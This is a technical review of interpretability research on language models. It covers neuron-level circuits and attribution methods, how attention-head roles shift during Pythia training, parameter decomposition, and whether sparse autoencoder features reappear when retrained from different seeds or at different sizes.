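Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and given "The parent" it should prefer "is". Some sentences separate the subject from its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". The measure $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. To test a circuit $C$, Arora and colleagues replaced every other unit of the same type with its average value and computed faithfulness:

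$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all units of that type ablated. If the score difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. They also measured completeness, which is the same ratio with the circuit ablated and everything else intact. A good circuit has faithfulness near 1 and completeness near 0.

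#### Measuring before the down-projection

The down-projection is the matrix $W_2$, the last step of an MLP block. Earlier comparisons with SAE features had used the block's output, *after* this matrix. Arora and colleagues used the activations just before it, which are the neurons themselves. (Llama computes each one as a product of two numbers, only one of which has passed through a nonlinearity.)

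The change matters because a single neuron, when it fires, changes nearly all of the output's 4,096 coordinates. A circuit can capture this effect with one neuron but may need thousands of output coordinates to do the same. Arora and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the hidden layer has a privileged basis and the output does not. With the same attribution method, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than those made of output coordinates. They were still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features.

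#### Replacing integrated gradients with RelP

The second change concerns how to choose the units. Testing every neuron by ablation is slow, so researchers usually estimate each neuron's importance from gradients and keep the neurons with the highest scores. The standard method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's value in small steps from its value on a contrasting input $x'$ ("The parent") to its value on the original input $x$ ("The parents"). At each step it measures how sensitive $m$ is to the neuron, and it multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change:

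$$\mathrm{IG}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{v(x') + \frac{i}{n}\Delta v}, \qquad \Delta v = v(x) - v(x')$$

Arora and colleagues used ten steps, each requiring its own backward pass through the model. The resulting estimates can be noisy in deep networks.

RelP, which Jafari and colleagues (2025) developed at about the same time, needs only one backward pass. It treats the model as linear around the current input and multiplies $\Delta v$ by the gradient of this simplified model. To make the model linear, RelP fixes the attention weights, the scaling factor in each normalisation and the nonlinear part of each activation function at their current values.

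Llama's activation function, $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, shows why this helps. At $x = 2$ the function returns about 1.76. Its true slope there is 1.09, so multiplying slope by input gives 2.18, which credits the input with more than the function's output. RelP holds $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ fixed and gets $0.88 \times 2 = 1.76$, which matches the output exactly.

Input times gradient also double-counts products. If activations of 3 and 4 multiply to give 12, it assigns 12 to each of them, or 24 in total. RelP halves the gradient through each factor, so each receives 6 and the credit adds up to 12. Arora and colleagues used the simplified model only to rank the neurons, then tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

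With both changes, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, comparable to SAE features. The circuit may contain fewer than 200 distinct neurons, because the study counts a neuron separately at each token position. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons in total. Neurons also did well when the method had no contrasting inputs. Arora and colleagues report supporting results for Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

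The 200 neurons explain only part of how the model handles agreement, because these circuits contain only MLP neurons and leave the attention heads intact. The test sentences follow just four simple templates. The SAEs came from one published collection, so a better dictionary might still beat neurons. The circuits are also much less sparse in connections than in neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

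### From Dallas to Austin

A second experiment tested whether the neurons in a circuit can be interpreted as steps of reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had used features learned by a cross-layer transcoder, a type of dictionary, to study how a language model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found groups of features for the intermediate step, Texas, and for the answer, Austin. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version of the model fine-tuned for chat, the same kind of question.

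Their method found 257 neurons with a high attribution score. They picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant and checked the model's prediction. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling any of the other groups except "state" also changed the top prediction in line with the group's label.

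Neuron 8079 of layer 23 belongs to the "say a capital" group, and its description mentions the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. Changing this neuron's activation alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions of this kind.

The six groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model with a different kind of unit. This is encouraging, but people chose the 23 neurons from 257 by their labels, knowing the earlier result, and excluded 12 others by hand. The interventions are better evidence than the grouping, because the model's answers did not depend on the labels.

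### Finding a job and finding a neuron again

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* takes the small share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most network behaviours. Arora and colleagues recommend using neurons as far as possible before turning to learned features. Although these recommendations conflict, the measurements are compatible, because the first study tested whether a neuron has a counterpart in another model and the second tested whether a few neurons are enough to control a behaviour in the same model.

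A simplified example shows how both can be true. Suppose a behaviour depends on 16 independent signals of equal strength. In run A, each of 16 neurons carries one signal. In run B, each of 16 neurons carries an equal mixture of all the signals, with the signs chosen so that no two mixtures are correlated. Ignoring the nonlinearity, 16 neurons are enough to reproduce the behaviour in either run, so the two circuits are equally small and faithful. But the correlation between any neuron in A and any neuron in B has a magnitude of only $1/\sqrt{16} = 0.25$. No neuron would count as universal, even though the two groups carry the same information.

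The 200 agreement neurons could also be unusually easy to match. Nandan and colleagues found that universal neurons have a disproportionate effect on GPT-2 Small's predictions, so a circuit chosen for its effect on the output might contain many of them. Arora and colleagues did not compare their circuits between seeds. Doing so would be useful, because neurons that recur for one behaviour could still support a general explanation of it, even if most of the network's neurons don't recur.

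Neurons are also useful for studying how a model develops because they give its activations exactly at every checkpoint and need no extra training. An SAE only approximates the activations, and the error can affect the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues allowed the SAE circuits in their comparison to include this error as an extra unit. Fitting a separate SAE to each of Pythia-160m's 12 layers at all 154 checkpoints would mean training 1,848 SAEs, which might differ partly because SAEs trained from different seeds can learn different features.

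### Whether a neuron keeps its job

Within one training run, a neuron keeps its index but its function may change, though there is less evidence about this than about differences between seeds. Nandan and colleagues (2025) examined five GPT-2 Small models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps (25%, 50% and 75% of training). The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% to 5.7%. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Neurons in the last two layers were the most persistent, at over 90%, and those in layers 2 to 5 were the least persistent.

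This is good evidence that individual neurons keep some property over long stretches of training, but it shows only that a neuron still has a close match in other models, not that it still responds to the same thing. A neuron that matched a comma detector at 100,000 steps and a year detector at 300,000 would count as persistent. Such switches may be rare, but the measure cannot detect them. The study also covers only the few percent of neurons that were universal, and it starts a quarter of the way through training, so it would miss any rapid early changes like those Ranadive and colleagues saw in image classifiers.

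A more direct test would run two checkpoints on the same varied text, correlate each neuron's activations across them, then ablate the neuron in both and compare the effects. The same test would work before and after fine-tuning. Arora and colleagues traced agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and capitals in the chat version, so those two circuits cannot show whether fine-tuning moved a function to different neurons.

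RelP would make it computationally practical to repeat the test for a whole circuit. One could find the agreement neurons at one checkpoint, then measure the faithfulness of the same list of indices at the next. If the old list is still faithful, its neurons can still handle agreement together. If it is not, but a new list of similar size is, agreement has moved to other neurons, even though each index still refers to the same position in the network.

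## Attention heads and MLP blocks: roles that outlast the parts performing them

Researchers have seen roles move from one attention head to another during training. Heads suit this kind of study because there are few of them (144 in Pythia-160m) and because several of their roles have simple tests. Each test scores every head for one role, such as copying a name, and researchers can repeat it at each checkpoint to see whether the same heads still score highest.

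### Scoring a head's role

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) used tests from earlier work to track four roles through the training of Pythia models.

An induction head copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. To test a head for this behavior, researchers give the model a sequence of tokens followed by a copy of the same sequence. The head's score is its average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence.

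A successor head raises the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Wednesday" after "Tuesday". Its test uses only the model's weights:

$$M = W_U\,W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Here $W_E$ holds the token embeddings, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP block, $W_{OV}$ is the product of the head's value and output matrices, and $W_U$ turns a vector into a score for every token. For any two words, $M$ gives how much the head would raise the score of one if it attended to the other. The head passes the test for "Tuesday" if it raises the score of "Wednesday" more than that of anything else in a list of numbers, days and months. The head's overall score is the share of items for which it passes.

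A name-mover head copies a name from earlier in the prompt. The test for this role measures how often that name is among the five tokens whose logits the head raises most, assuming the head puts all its attention on the name.

A copy-suppression head attends to an earlier word that the model is already likely to repeat, and lowers its probability. To score it, researchers ablate everything the head does except copy suppression, and compare the damage with that from ablating the whole head:

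$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{rest}}}{D_{\text{head}}}$$

Both terms measure how much ablation changes the model's predictions, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If ablating the whole head gives a divergence of 0.05 and ablating the rest gives 0.02, the score is 0.6.

These scores need no matching, since they describe what a head does with tokens. But most of them measure only part of what a head does. The induction score measures where a head attends but not what it writes, while the successor and name-mover scores measure what a head would write but not whether it attends to the right place. A high score therefore needs support from an intervention. When Tigges and colleagues analysed a circuit in detail, they generally counted a head only if it scored above 10% and ablating it hurt performance.

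### Finding a circuit by its edges

Tigges and colleagues treated the model as a graph to find which heads and MLP blocks take part in a task. An edge is what one component's output contributes, through the residual stream, to a later component's input.

An edge matters if corrupting it changes the answer. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should assign "Mary" a higher probability than "John". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", "John" should be more probable. Patching each edge in turn with its value from the altered prompt is accurate but slow, especially in larger models, which have more edges to test.

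Tigges and colleagues instead estimated the effect of each edge from gradients, with a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) \approx (z'_u - z_u)\cdot \overline{\nabla_v L}$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's outputs on the original and altered prompts, and $\overline{\nabla_v L}$ is the sensitivity of the loss to the receiver's input, averaged over several points between the two prompts. The number of passes needed to score all edges does not depend on the size of the model.

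They then kept the edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, and searched for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when every other edge was corrupted. They considered circuits with up to 5% of the model's edges. A circuit that passes this test is faithful but may leave out parts that matter, and Tigges and colleagues note that no definitive test for completeness exists.

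### Four tasks over 300 billion tokens

They repeated the search at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on four tasks:

| Task | Example prompt | Preferred continuation | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary", not "John" | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he", not "she" | 70 |
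| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | a number above 32 | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", not "is" | 200 |

Each model had trained on 300 billion tokens. Earlier studies of how such mechanisms develop covered at most 50 million tokens, and in them the components seemed to stay fixed once they had formed.

All the models except the smallest eventually performed about equally well and learned each task after a similar number of tokens. On the indirect-object task, though, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters (which Tigges and colleagues tested only for behaviour) learned more slowly than the one with 410 million.

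The roles appeared at about the same time as the abilities they support. In most models, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion training tokens, and the greater-than ability followed immediately. Name-mover heads formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance on indirect object identification.

The heads that filled these roles then changed. In Pythia-160m, head 6 of layer 4, written (4,6), became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. The main successor head, (5,9), lost its role towards the end of training, just as (11,0) showed more of the same behaviour. That role moved from the middle of the network to its last layer, so even describing it as "a successor head in layer 5" would have become inaccurate.

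Performance on the tasks stayed steady through these changes. The total successor score of the heads in the circuit also fell late in training without harming performance. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have been performing the role, each with a larger effect on the output. A role score measures how closely a head fits a description, and it can fall even if the model relies on the role as much as before.

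The circuits as a whole also kept changing. Their overlap with the final circuit rose over training but fluctuated between checkpoints, and the gendered-pronoun circuit changed substantially even late in training. Larger models had steadier circuits with more components. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 for gendered pronouns to 0.9 for greater-than. In larger models more heads shared the same role, so the extra heads were not necessarily more specialised.

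### The three steps for indirect objects

A model could replace its heads and keep the same algorithm, or change both. To tell which had happened, Tigges and colleagues worked out how Pythia-160m handles indirect objects at the end of training. On the prompt about John and Mary, the computation has three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. In larger models, duplicate-token heads, which attend from a word to its earlier copy, also contribute.
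2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this information to send a signal about which name to avoid.
3. Name-mover heads use the signal to attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of "John".

At each checkpoint they tested, they identified the heads that filled each role at that point and measured how much of the step these heads accounted for:

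$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of the heads with the expected role}}{\text{effect of all heads that could act at this step}}$$

The effect is how much ablating the heads changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" through the relevant path alone. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads. They stayed steady once the circuit had formed, with no sharp shifts when individual heads changed roles. The pattern also held in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

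This is good evidence that the algorithm survived, because the shares would have fallen if heads with another role had taken over. But when a share is just above 50%, heads that the description does not cover account for almost half of that step. The test for the first step is also loose, because any head with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score passed, subject to a manual check. The measurements also start only once the circuit contains every role, so they cannot show whether the model used an earlier algorithm and later abandoned it.

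### Heads are unstable too

In this study, heads lost and gained roles, although Biderman and colleagues describe these units as neurons (Stella Biderman is an author of both papers). The study therefore gives no reason to think that researchers can avoid instability by studying heads instead of neurons. The set of roles and the way they feed into one another did last.

Even this conclusion is based on limited evidence. Tigges and colleagues tracked the algorithm for only one of the four tasks, used models from a single family trained on the same data, and did not study fine-tuning. They chose tasks that small models can do, and they think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, would show different trends.

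Changing the seed can move a role as well, as Rivière and Trott found for the heads that tell word senses apart.

A study of training data suggests why a role might be more dependable than any head that fills it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each training sample $z$ contributes to a particular head's role:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h}\mathcal{L}(z)^{\top}\,\hat{H}^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_h} f$$

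Here, $\theta_h$ is the head's own weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, $f$ is a test of the role, and $\hat{H}$ approximates the curvature of the loss. A sample has a large influence if training on it would move the head's weights in a direction that strongly affects the test. For induction heads, the most influential samples were highly repetitive, and many came from LaTeX or XML files.

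Chen and colleagues then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters through the period in which induction heads form. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random samples had no such effect. But the heads eventually reached similar induction scores in every case. Scores still rose noticeably when they discarded a random 95% of the samples.

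In the 14-million-parameter model, samples chosen for their influence on one induction head also affected the others. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training distribution as a whole causes the heads to form, and that particular samples mainly change how fast they do. If so, training on most text would keep favoring *some* induction heads, which could restore the role when one head loses it. The experiments cover only how heads form, so they do not test this explanation of later changes.

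### Why removing a head can change little

A model can also compensate for a missing head without further training, an effect called self-repair. Suppose head A adds 3 to the difference between the scores for "Mary" and "John". When a researcher ablates A, a later head B responds to the changed residual stream and adds 2 more than usual. The difference falls by only 1, so the ablation measures only a third of A's normal contribution. If B added 3 more than usual, the difference would not change and A would seem to contribute nothing.

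An ablation score measures how much the model depends on a head given everything else in the network, which complicates comparisons between checkpoints. If head B learns to compensate for head A between two checkpoints, A's ablation score falls even though A still does the same thing. A researcher who tracked only ablation scores could mistake this drop for a change in A's role.

Path patching, which Tigges and colleagues used to measure the three steps, partly avoids the problem. It changes one head's output, holds all other heads at their normal values, and records what the receiving heads would then compute. Heads before the receiving heads therefore cannot compensate, but components after the receiving heads still can.

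Tigges and colleagues think self-repair plausibly helped keep performance steady while roles moved between heads, but they leave the mechanism to future work. Self-repair happens during a single run of the model with fixed weights, whereas heads (5,9) and (11,0) changed roles over many weight updates. A head that already compensates for another might be able to take over its role with little disruption, but their study did not test this.

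### What a whole MLP block hides

Tigges and colleagues gave MLP blocks no role scores. In their view, little is understood about what these blocks and their neurons do beyond a particular task. The agreement and gendered-pronoun tasks depend mainly on MLP blocks, so for these tasks the study shows which components take part but cannot show whether the algorithm stayed the same.

MLP blocks are easy to find again at later checkpoints, largely because there are so few of them. Pythia-160m has 12. If a circuit uses 10 of them at one checkpoint and 10 at another, the two sets must share at least 8. Their Jaccard overlap is therefore at least 0.67, whatever the blocks are doing. A researcher could report a stable set of MLP blocks even if everything inside them had changed.

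*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* divides each weight matrix of a small language model into simple pieces and looks at which inputs each piece responds to. In the output matrix of the MLP block in layer 2, several pieces respond to the first character of an emoticon. Others help to predict object pronouns or a closing angle bracket. It would be true to say that this block matters for predicting pronouns, but that description would not separate the pieces that help with pronouns from those that respond to emoticons.

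### Dividing the weights along other lines

The pieces come from parameter decomposition, which tries to replace the architecture's divisions with learned ones. An early version, described in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), split a network into parts that add up to the original weights and kept only the few parts most important for each input. A later version made the parts simpler and trained a function to predict which ones an input needs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere, extended this approach to a whole language model.

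Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each piece $u_c v_c^\top$ measures the input's component along the direction $v_c$ and writes a proportional amount along $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ should be small. At every token position, a separate network predicts each piece's importance $g_c$, from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (the model needs it). The training objective favors having as few important pieces as possible while preserving the model's output.

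The method also multiplies each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, and requires the output to stay roughly the same. An unimportant piece may therefore be absent, fully present or anything in between, in any combination with the others. Some of these combinations are random, and an optimiser chooses others to change the output as much as possible.

Without this strict requirement, the method could invent one piece for each training example, switch on only that piece, and reproduce the model's answers without describing how the model works. The requirement rules out this trivial solution because such pieces would interfere with each other if several were present at once.

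#### What the decomposition found

The target model had four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters. The method divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, of which 205 were needed at an average token position. Giving the method up to four times as much capacity did not increase the number of active pieces. The count therefore depends less on the researcher's choices, though two decompositions might still produce different pieces.

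Most of the pieces in the query and key matrices have weights in several heads. The attention scores of head $h$ depend on the product of its query and key matrices, which splits into pairs of pieces:

$$W_{QK}^{h} = \sum_{c,c'} v_{Q,c}\,\bigl(u_{Q,c}^{h}\cdot u_{K,c'}^{h}\bigr)\,v_{K,c'}^{\top}$$

Only the number in brackets depends on the head. Each pair therefore reads the same two directions in every head, and each head gives the pair a different strength. (The formula leaves out the model's encoding of token positions.)

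One query piece and one key piece, both active on more than 96% of tokens, produce attention to the previous token in several heads of layer 1 (the second layer). Head 1 puts about 60% of its attention there, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. Ablating the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other query pieces had little effect. The query piece also combines with a key piece that responds to punctuation and line breaks, and this pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. A head can therefore be too small a unit, because a behaviour extends beyond it, and also too large, because it takes part in several behaviours.

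This suggests another explanation for the changes in Pythia-160m. If one mechanism drove several successor heads, head (5,9) could have weakened while head (11,0) strengthened because the mechanism shifted between layers, without a new head developing the function from scratch. Testing this would require decomposing the model at several checkpoints.

#### How faithful the pieces are

With random combinations of unimportant pieces present, the decomposed model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, which the original model had reached after about 27% of its training. Keeping only the important pieces gave losses of 2.94 to 3.02, equivalent to 8% to 12% of training. When an optimiser searched for damaging combinations, the decomposition performed reasonably well after about 20 steps but failed completely after 160.

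The same test exposes a weakness in many circuits. On "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Six pieces alone raised this to 0.895, so they would look like a small, excellent circuit. But when the optimiser brought back damaging amounts of the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit trained to withstand such combinations needed 150 pieces, and the probability still dropped to 0.443. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that this problem probably affects much of the literature on finding subnetworks. It could also affect Tigges and colleagues' circuits, since they corrupted everything outside a circuit at once and did not search for the most damaging combination.

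#### The cost of tracking pieces over training

According to the training settings in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the decomposition processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the 52 billion used to train the model itself. At that rate, decomposing 154 checkpoints separately would take about 2 trillion tokens, nearly 40 times as many as the original training. Variants that need less compute may help. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies parameter decomposition to GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b with 2 billion training tokens, although the two methods differ too much to compare their compute directly.

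No published study appears to have followed these pieces through training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* proposes doing so as future work, by expressing each weight update in terms of existing pieces. An update might strengthen one piece, weaken another, or add something that no existing piece can represent. The same approach could describe how fine-tuning changes a model's weights.

The closest existing work covers only the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for each word. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses a crosscoder to train a single dictionary on the rows of this matrix from many checkpoints. Each feature keeps the same index across checkpoints, though its direction and strength can change, so there is no need to match features between separately trained dictionaries. However, the solution is not unique, and another dictionary could divide the same rows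 differently.

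## Sparse features within one model: which ones reappear when the dictionary is retrained

Neurons, attention heads and MLP blocks are parts of the model, so they stay the same as long as its weights do. The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) belong to a separate network, and retraining that network can give different features even when the model is unchanged. Before tracking features as a model changes, researchers can therefore test how well they can be tracked when only the SAE is retrained.

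### How an SAE rewrites an activation

An SAE takes an activation vector $x$, such as the residual stream at one token, computes a value for each feature in its dictionary, and rebuilds the vector from those values:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most of the values to zero and allows no negative ones. The vector $d_i$, a column of the decoder matrix, is the direction of feature $i$. When the feature is active, the SAE adds $f_i(x)$ times this direction to its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The matching row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when the feature is active. Training minimises

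$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises descriptions that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some SAEs also have the third term, which revives features that have stopped activating, for example by training them to reconstruct what the active features leave out.

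SAEs differ mainly in how they keep the values sparse. The ReLU type penalises their sum. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. BatchTopK applies the limit as an average over a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. On GPT-2 Small, a TopK SAE with 16,384 features and $k = 64$ approximates each 768-number vector as a weighted sum of at most 64 directions.

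A dictionary can have many more features than the vector has coordinates, so unrelated properties don't have to share a feature the way they share a polysemantic neuron. Features can also point in any direction, which suits the residual stream, where single coordinates have little meaning. However, the reconstruction is only approximate, and Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from neurons can be about as small as those built from features.

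Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find the one correct list of a model's features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit splits into simpler ones). Retraining an SAE from another seed tests whether its set of features is unique, and changing the dictionary size tests whether the set is complete and atomic.

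### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160m. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs and varied only the random initial weights.

Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to match the two SAEs' features one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this test, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with 131,072 features each shared 30%.

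Unrelated directions rarely reach a cosine of 0.7, so most of these matches are probably real. The cosines also formed a high cluster and a low cluster, which makes the cutoff less arbitrary than the one for universal neurons.

Training SAEs with more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each still had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature it was paired with in the other SAE seemed to respond to single characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only one SAE could easily have missed the court citation feature.

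Paulo and Belrose also learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. They think another group's success in matching Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers probably depended on that shared seed. Studies of reproducibility therefore need SAEs with independent starting weights.

### How often each feature comes back

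With two SAEs, a feature either has a match or does not. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how *often* each feature reappears. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features and $k = 64$, on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE saw a billion tokens of web text in the same order. They then took every feature $i$ in one SAE and looked for it in the other 95:

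$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j \cos\!\left(d_i,\, d_j^{(s)}\right) \ge 0.7\right]$$

A feature with $\hat{p} = 0.8$ has a match in 76 of the 95.

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, and most features lay near one extreme or the other. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They found that 52.2% of features were stable and 9.8% unstable. Given the overall average, the remaining 38% must have reappeared in roughly 60% of the other SAEs on average.

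The average is also the expected share of features that match between two seeds, so it can be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. The studies differ in model, dictionary size and where they recorded activations. They also used different matching rules, since Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and let several features have the same partner. Switching to one-to-one matching barely changed which features matched, so allowing shared partners cannot explain the gap.

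Unstable features are more likely than stable ones to respond to substrings, and less likely to respond to phrases. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe each feature and kept the descriptions that best predicted when the feature was active. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features. "Phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable descriptions and 32.0% of the stable ones. For example, one unstable feature responds to words beginning with "Tro", and one stable feature responds to reflexive pronouns.

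#### Removing stable and unstable features

To find out how much stable and unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random features of one group from the SAE's reconstruction. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference (4 × 0.18% = 0.72%).

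Even so, removing the unstable features barely reduced the share of variance the SAE explained, while removing the stable ones reduced it much more. The researchers saw the same pattern in next-token prediction when they put the reduced reconstructions back into GPT-2.

The features that are hardest to find again therefore tend to be those that matter least individually, which makes SAEs look better than the raw match rates do. However, the experiment averaged over ordinary text, and a rare feature may matter a great deal on the few inputs that activate it. An unstable feature may still be important for explaining one of those inputs.

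### The same subspace, divided differently

A feature can fail to reappear because the new SAE missed some information, or because the new SAE divided the same information along different lines. Suppose that one SAE has three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). In another SAE, the three features are the rows of

$$\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & -1 \\ 2 & -1 & 2 \\ -1 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

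These rows also have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so the two SAEs' features span the same three-dimensional space. The cosine between an axis and a row is an entry of the matrix, either 0.67 or −0.33. No pair reaches 0.7, so the count of shared features is zero even though the subspaces are identical.

Such descriptions can be equally sparse. The first SAE writes the activation (4, 1, 4) with the values 4, 1 and 4, and the second writes it with 2, 5 and 2. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, using three features whose values add up to 9, so neither a TopK limit nor a penalty on the sum favors one over the other.

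The activation (1, 0, 0) does distinguish the two SAEs. The first needs one feature to represent it, while the second would need the values 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, and an SAE cannot use negative values. If each property often occurs on its own, training should therefore favour the axes. The ambiguity remains only if the three properties nearly always occur together.

#### Evidence from GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this kind of ambiguity in GPT-2. They compared how many dimensions the stable and unstable features occupy, using a measure called effective rank:

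$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\!\left(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\right), \qquad q_k = \frac{s_k}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Here $s_k$ are the singular values of the matrix whose columns are the features' directions. If the directions spread evenly over $r$ dimensions, the effective rank is $r$. For samples of equal size, the effective rank was about 450 to 500 for unstable features and about 620 for stable ones, out of 768 dimensions. The main directions of the unstable features in one SAE also accounted for the unstable features of other SAEs nearly as well as for its own.

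Even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture, on average, 59% of the variance of any set of directions in this space, so two SAEs would overlap a good deal by chance. More convincingly, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their directions alone, and it worked almost equally well on other SAEs. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was around 0.7. Unstable features therefore tend to lie in the same part of the space in every run.

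Another test used artificial data with known features. Of 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The SAEs' versions of the plane were still much more alike than chance would produce.

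Crowding many features into a few dimensions is therefore enough to make them unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. Where crowding is the cause, researchers should look for the same subspace in the next run, since the individual directions depend partly on the seed.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features each, on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They used stitching, which inserts a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures whether the reconstruction improves.

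Inserting a feature from the larger SAE usually improved the reconstruction if the feature had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE (no cosine similarity of 0.7 or more), because it added information the smaller SAE had missed. If the feature did have a close counterpart, inserting it usually made the reconstruction worse, because the stitched SAE then counted the same information twice. Such features had to replace their counterparts. By adding the new features and swapping the others, Leask and colleagues moved step by step from an SAE with 768 features to one with 12,288.

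Larger SAEs are more complete, but their features may be less atomic. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can give each of the nine combinations its own feature, so only one is active. The larger SAE's description is sparser, even though "blue" and "square" are the simpler parts.

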